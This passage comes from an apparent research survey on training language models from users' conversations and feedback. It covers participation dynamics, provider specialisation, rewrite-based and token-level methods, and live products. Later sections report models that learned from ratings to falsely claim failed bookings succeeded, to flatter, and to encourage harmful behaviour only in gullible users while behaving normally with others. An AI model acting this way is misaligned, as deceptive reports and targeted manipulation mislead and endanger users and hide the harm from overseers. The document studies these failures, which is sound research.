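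Their remedy is to train for the worst mix of users within some distance of the observed one, which gives extra weight to high-loss examples. The method doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. In the autocomplete test, it raised the share of people willing to continue with the African-American English tweets from 0.7 to 0.85, but served the other group slightly worse. It can also give too much weight to noise or to data from malicious users, because both look like data from a badly served minority.

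In *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2023) instead choose each model with later rounds in mind, accepting some errors now to keep a minority from leaving. This worked better than several methods that account for only the current round, but it was again tested only with simulated users.

A classifier can learn from an example it got wrong, because the label gives the right answer. A language model trained only on pass-or-fail rewards has no such label, so giving hard tasks more weight in training would help with tasks it sometimes solves but not with those it never solves. Keeping the users who bring those unsolved tasks would therefore not be enough to improve the service they get.

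### When users can choose another provider

Users who leave one service may go to another, which can then learn from their data. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, analyse several providers that each retrain on their own users, while users move towards whichever provider serves them best. The paper proves that the average error across all users never rises. Apart from some finely balanced cases that a small change can upset, the only stable outcomes are those where each group of users uses a single provider.

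In Dean and colleagues' model, a "group" can be a type of task instead of a type of person, so one user might take different jobs to different systems. As an illustration, they suggest that if one language model is better at creative work and another at homework, each may receive more of the prompts it already handles well. Their proofs assume that each group's error is a convex function of the provider's parameters, which isn't true of a neural network's weights.

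Specialisation can also settle into a poor arrangement. Suppose, in an example like one of theirs, that 45% of users want a setting of 0, another 45% want 1, and the remaining 10% want 5. Each user's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the setting they want and the one they get. With two providers, the best arrangement is for one to choose 0.5 and serve both large groups while the other chooses 5, which gives an average dissatisfaction of 0.225. But if one provider chooses 0 and serves only the first group, while the other serves the remaining two with a compromise of about 1.7, the average is 1.31 and no user would gain by switching providers.

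More providers usually help overall. When Dean and colleagues added providers in a simulation with 50 groups, total error fell, although some groups ended up worse off.

Specialisation also limits what a model can learn through reinforcement learning. When a provider loses a type of user, its model gets no practice on their tasks unless the provider buys or writes similar ones. The model's success rate on those tasks may then stay low, which gives those users no reason to return.

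### What new users add

If a company's new users send the same mix of requests as its existing ones, the system's updates stay the same on average but become less noisy. Four times as many independent requests halve the random error. This can matter for rare tasks, which may otherwise appear too seldom to have much effect. For tasks that are already common, a company with a verifier can get more practice by sampling more responses to the requests it has.

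Users with harder tasks add more signal if the model sometimes succeeds at them. A task with a 0% success rate may become useful later if practice on demanding tasks improves skills it also needs, as happened in the arithmetic experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue. If its success rate rises to 2%, its signal rises from zero to about 0.02. The demanding tasks stop being useful as the model masters them. If their success rate reaches 95% in the example above, the average signal falls from 0.108 to 0.043, and further progress depends on users bringing harder tasks.

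New users can also bring better feedback on familiar tasks. Suppose ordinary users approve of 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, while specialists approve of 95% and 5%. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance of approval is 0.5 + 0.1p from ordinary users and 0.05 + 0.9p from specialists, so the same increase in p raises the specialists' approval nine times as much. The variance of the reward is a poor measure of this difference, because users who approve half of all answers at random produce the maximum variance of 0.25 but teach the model nothing about correctness.

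Some users also supply part of the solution. A mathematician who pastes in the first half of a proof, or points out which step failed, could help the model sometimes solve a task on which its success rate is otherwise 0%, like the human-written openings in the experiments by Qu and colleagues. Only experiments with real conversations can show how often the model then learns to succeed without that help.

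## What has training on users' conversations shown?

Training on logged conversations has made language models better at following instructions and at giving answers people prefer. Most of the experiments score a single response to each request, so they don't show whether the models can now solve problems they could never solve before. The experiments also show that this kind of training fails mainly by rewarding bad work that users approved of.

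People who dislike an answer often say so in their next message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again and gave feedback, such as a correction or clarification. Only 1.25% contained praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were attempts to get a better answer by giving feedback.

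### Rewriting the answer a user rejected

Suppose a user asks how to cut a heating bill, reads the answer, and writes "Can you give me some figures?" In Jin and colleagues' first method, the model rewrites its answer with the figures included. Training then makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely as a response to the first request. It maximises the average of

log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x, u) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, u) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x, u) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, u) ) ] ),

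where y⁺ is the rewrite, y⁻ is the original, x is the conversation up to that point and u is a written summary of the user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The bracket measures how far training has moved the model towards the rewrite and away from the original, compared with the reference model.

The model writes the new answer with the user's comment in its prompt, so it may produce an answer it would rarely have written without the comment.

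The second method covers requests that drew no complaint. The model writes 64 answers to each without a hint, a separate reward model scores them using the user's preferences, and the best and worst answers form the training pair. Because the model gets no hint, the usual sampling limit applies.

Both methods started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already followed instructions. The table gives win rates or scores in percent. For the WildChat column, another language model compared the answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The other two columns show results from standard tests of responses to instructions.

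| Training | WildChat users' requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites made without the user's comment | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites made with the user's comment | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model that ignores the user | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model that sees the user's preferences | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

The users' comments account for only part of these gains. On WildChat requests, rewriting gained 19.5 points with the comment and 13.8 without it. On the two standard tests, the comment added about one point or less. Filtering mattered more, since most of the improvement disappeared when Jin and colleagues stopped using reward models to discard poor rewrites.

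Jin and colleagues had no real conversations to use for reasoning, so they simulated users who pointed out which step of a maths solution was wrong without correcting it. Training on 10,000 such exchanges raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users' feedback drew on the work of people who had already checked every step, so it was better informed than many real users' feedback would be. Jin and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each test problem but reported only the average accuracy, so we can't tell whether the model learned to solve new problems or became more reliable on those it could already solve.

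### Comparing the answer before and after the reply

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid writing a new answer. They show the model the user's reply and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token of the original answer. The advantage of token i is

A_i = log( π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) ),

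where o is the user's reply.

Suppose a user asks for the year the French Revolution began, and the model writes "1789, when the Estates-General met". The user replies, "Just the year, please." When the probabilities are recalculated with that reply in the model's context, the probability of the comma after 1789 might fall from 60% to 6%, an advantage of −2.3. The probability of "1789" might rise from 80% to 96%, an advantage of +0.18. Training then makes the model more likely to write the year and less likely to add more. If the user had changed the subject instead, the probabilities would have barely changed, and the model would have learned almost nothing.

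The signal is limited by how well the model can interpret the user's reply. If a user writes "step 3 is wrong" and the model still can't identify the mistake, the probabilities won't shift in a useful direction. The update also acts only on tokens in the original answer, so it can make a wrong proof less likely without ever producing a correct one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations (about 50,000 exchanges) that other researchers had selected because they contained signs of feedback. The last column below shows the result of training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations.

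| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

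Instruction following improved in every case, while maths and coding improved in one case and got slightly worse in two. Two models from another family gained at most 1.8 points on any benchmark. These changes are small, but training models to imitate the logged answers did far worse, cutting Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Older models had written those answers, and many users had complained about them.

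A model can learn one user's preferences much faster. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its starting version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's preferences flipped after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its style. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a malicious user could exploit this, because the method doesn't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to make the model unsafe.

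Training on conversations can also turn one user's preference into the default for everyone. Suppose a user asks for a summary of under 100 words and then replies, "That's too long, I like bullet points, and will it rain tomorrow?" The length limit was part of the task, the bullet points are a preference, and the weather is unrelated. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have the model split replies into these three kinds of content. The model learns the first kind as default behaviour, and a separate add-on learns when to apply the second. The third kind leads to no update.

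### Learning general lessons from experience

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, propose a loop for systems whose surroundings reply in words and give no score:

1. The model works on tasks, and software records its actions and the replies.
2. The model reads the records and writes down general lessons.
3. A copy without the lessons trains to match the token probabilities of a copy that has them in its prompt.
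4. The trained model goes back to work and produces new records.

Tests of the loop used two text games whose rules the model had to work out, not real users. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, a 4-billion-parameter model won 7.5% of games at first and 18.2% with its lessons in the prompt. After training on the lessons, it won 21.4% without them in the prompt. Training on the raw records instead left it at 7.8%.

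In the other game, Frozen Lake, a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 7.3% to 31.1% after training on its own lessons, but only to 22.7% after training on lessons from a larger model. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's advice required strategies the smaller one couldn't carry out. The model trained on its own lessons also beat the copy it was imitating, which scored 23.8%. They think this is because training covered many game positions that weren't used to write the lessons.

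These games are very small. Frozen Lake used a 3 × 3 grid with two holes. If the start and goal are always in opposite corners, as in the game's original instructions, there are only 21 possible layouts, so the 128 test maps must contain many repeats and probably match maps from training. The models also won some games before training, and the results are average success rates, so they don't show that training expanded what the models could do.

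### Products that train on use

A few companies already update products from live use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab feature on the suggestions that programmers accept or reject. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) reports that Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests in that time. The training is on-policy, meaning it uses suggestions made by the current version of the model, so Cursor needs fresh data for each update.

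After one such update, programmers saw 21% fewer suggestions and accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, they accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. The main gain was fewer unwanted suggestions. That makes the product better, but it isn't evidence that the model can write code it couldn't write before.

Behdin and colleagues also describe Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers, which began learning from live results in 2021. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches possible next. Lyft credits the system with over $30 million a year in extra revenue. The system isn't a language model, however, and it learns from what happened on each ride, which is much harder to get wrong than a customer's opinion of an answer.

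### When customers are thankful for failures

In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small models worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study covers 127 runs of up to a year, all with simulated users. It has one author, and the company that owns its code and data paid for it.

Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. Judged by the true result, a 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 13 points out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, it reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two. In five year-long runs, it also read the users' reactions. Those runs peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5.

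Kongsilp then used a separate, fixed model to judge reactions. One version of this judge scored politeness as approval. It gave an attempt full marks because a simulated shopper, who had received nothing, warmly thanked the model for trying. Scores in three of the five runs with this judge fell to between 0 and 3 points after the first night.

A stricter judge first checked whether the reaction contained a clear verdict. Four of the five runs that used it scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. This judge accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the true result was used. Nearly all the attempts it accepted were real successes. Kongsilp doesn't know why the gains faded.

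Across 97 runs, those that trained on a larger share of failures tended to end with lower scores (a correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence, because all the runs began at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a separate judge, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 points or below.

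In the successful runs, the model mostly learned to finish tasks. It bought something in 19% of test tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of training scored by the true result. The average score of a purchase didn't improve (67 before, 63 after). Yang likewise found that much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from finishing more responses within the token limit.

In a second benchmark, the model worked in customer service. Customers couldn't see the database, so they often thanked the model for changes it hadn't made correctly. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. Over 30 days, the share of tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed fell from 23% to 4%.

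Judging attempts by their true results didn't prevent a decline there either, and the same model's score fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its successful attempts were airline tasks, which it was already better at. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on phone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. These figures are rough because each condition had only three runs.

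### When a few users are easy to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed early on that the mix of users can change what a language model learns. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

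In another setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist, about problems such as drug use. Some users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and gave good ratings when it encouraged them. The rest were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving normally with everyone else.

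The training objective explains why such a small group can matter. Suppose 80% of independent users approve of sound advice and 10% approve of encouragement, while for gullible users the figures are 20% and 90%. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average approval of

0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 78.8%.

Encouraging everyone gets only 11.6% approval, but a model that can tell the groups apart gets 80.2% by encouraging only the gullible users. If the gullible group is smaller, the model learns this more slowly, but the same policy still scores best. The company would see approval rise by just 1.4 points, with no sign that 2% of its users were getting dangerous advice.

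Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model helped more, but in some settings the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead. The simulated users' descriptions were written to reveal who was gullible, so targeting gullible users may be harder with real people, who give less obvious clues.

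A test on a live chat service supports part of this. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained models to earn more "Love" reactions and randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts. Users left more "Love" reactions on versions whose training gave more weight to predicted reactions, but the version with the most weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily. Training on real users' approval can therefore produce unwanted behaviour, though the test didn't examine whether the model treated some users worse than others.

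OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Because the changes were released together, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

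### Changing the users and nothing else

To test whether the number of users matters, Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations from 1,268 people and another on the same amount of data from 10. The first did better on requests from other WildChat users, and its advantage grew with more data. But 1,268 people also bring a wider range of topics than 10, so the result could reflect more varied requests as much as more varied tastes.

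In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, about 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers that a beginner could follow. If a company gained many beginners, its model might therefore drift towards simpler explanations, unless the model could tell the two groups apart.

Jin and colleagues varied how many people supplied the data, and Williams and colleagues varied how many users were easy to manipulate. Neither experiment compared specialists with beginners or tested whether training on different users leads to expansion. Testing that would require using the same method to train copies of one model on equal numbers of conversations from each group, then giving every copy the same problems and the same large number of tries.

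Logged conversations would answer only part of the question, because the people in WildChat were replying to older versions of ChatGPT. They couldn't bring harder problems to a model that had improved, or stop using one that had got worse, as users do in the theories of performative prediction and participation. To measure those effects, a company would have to keep each group of users talking to its own copy of the model through several rounds of training.
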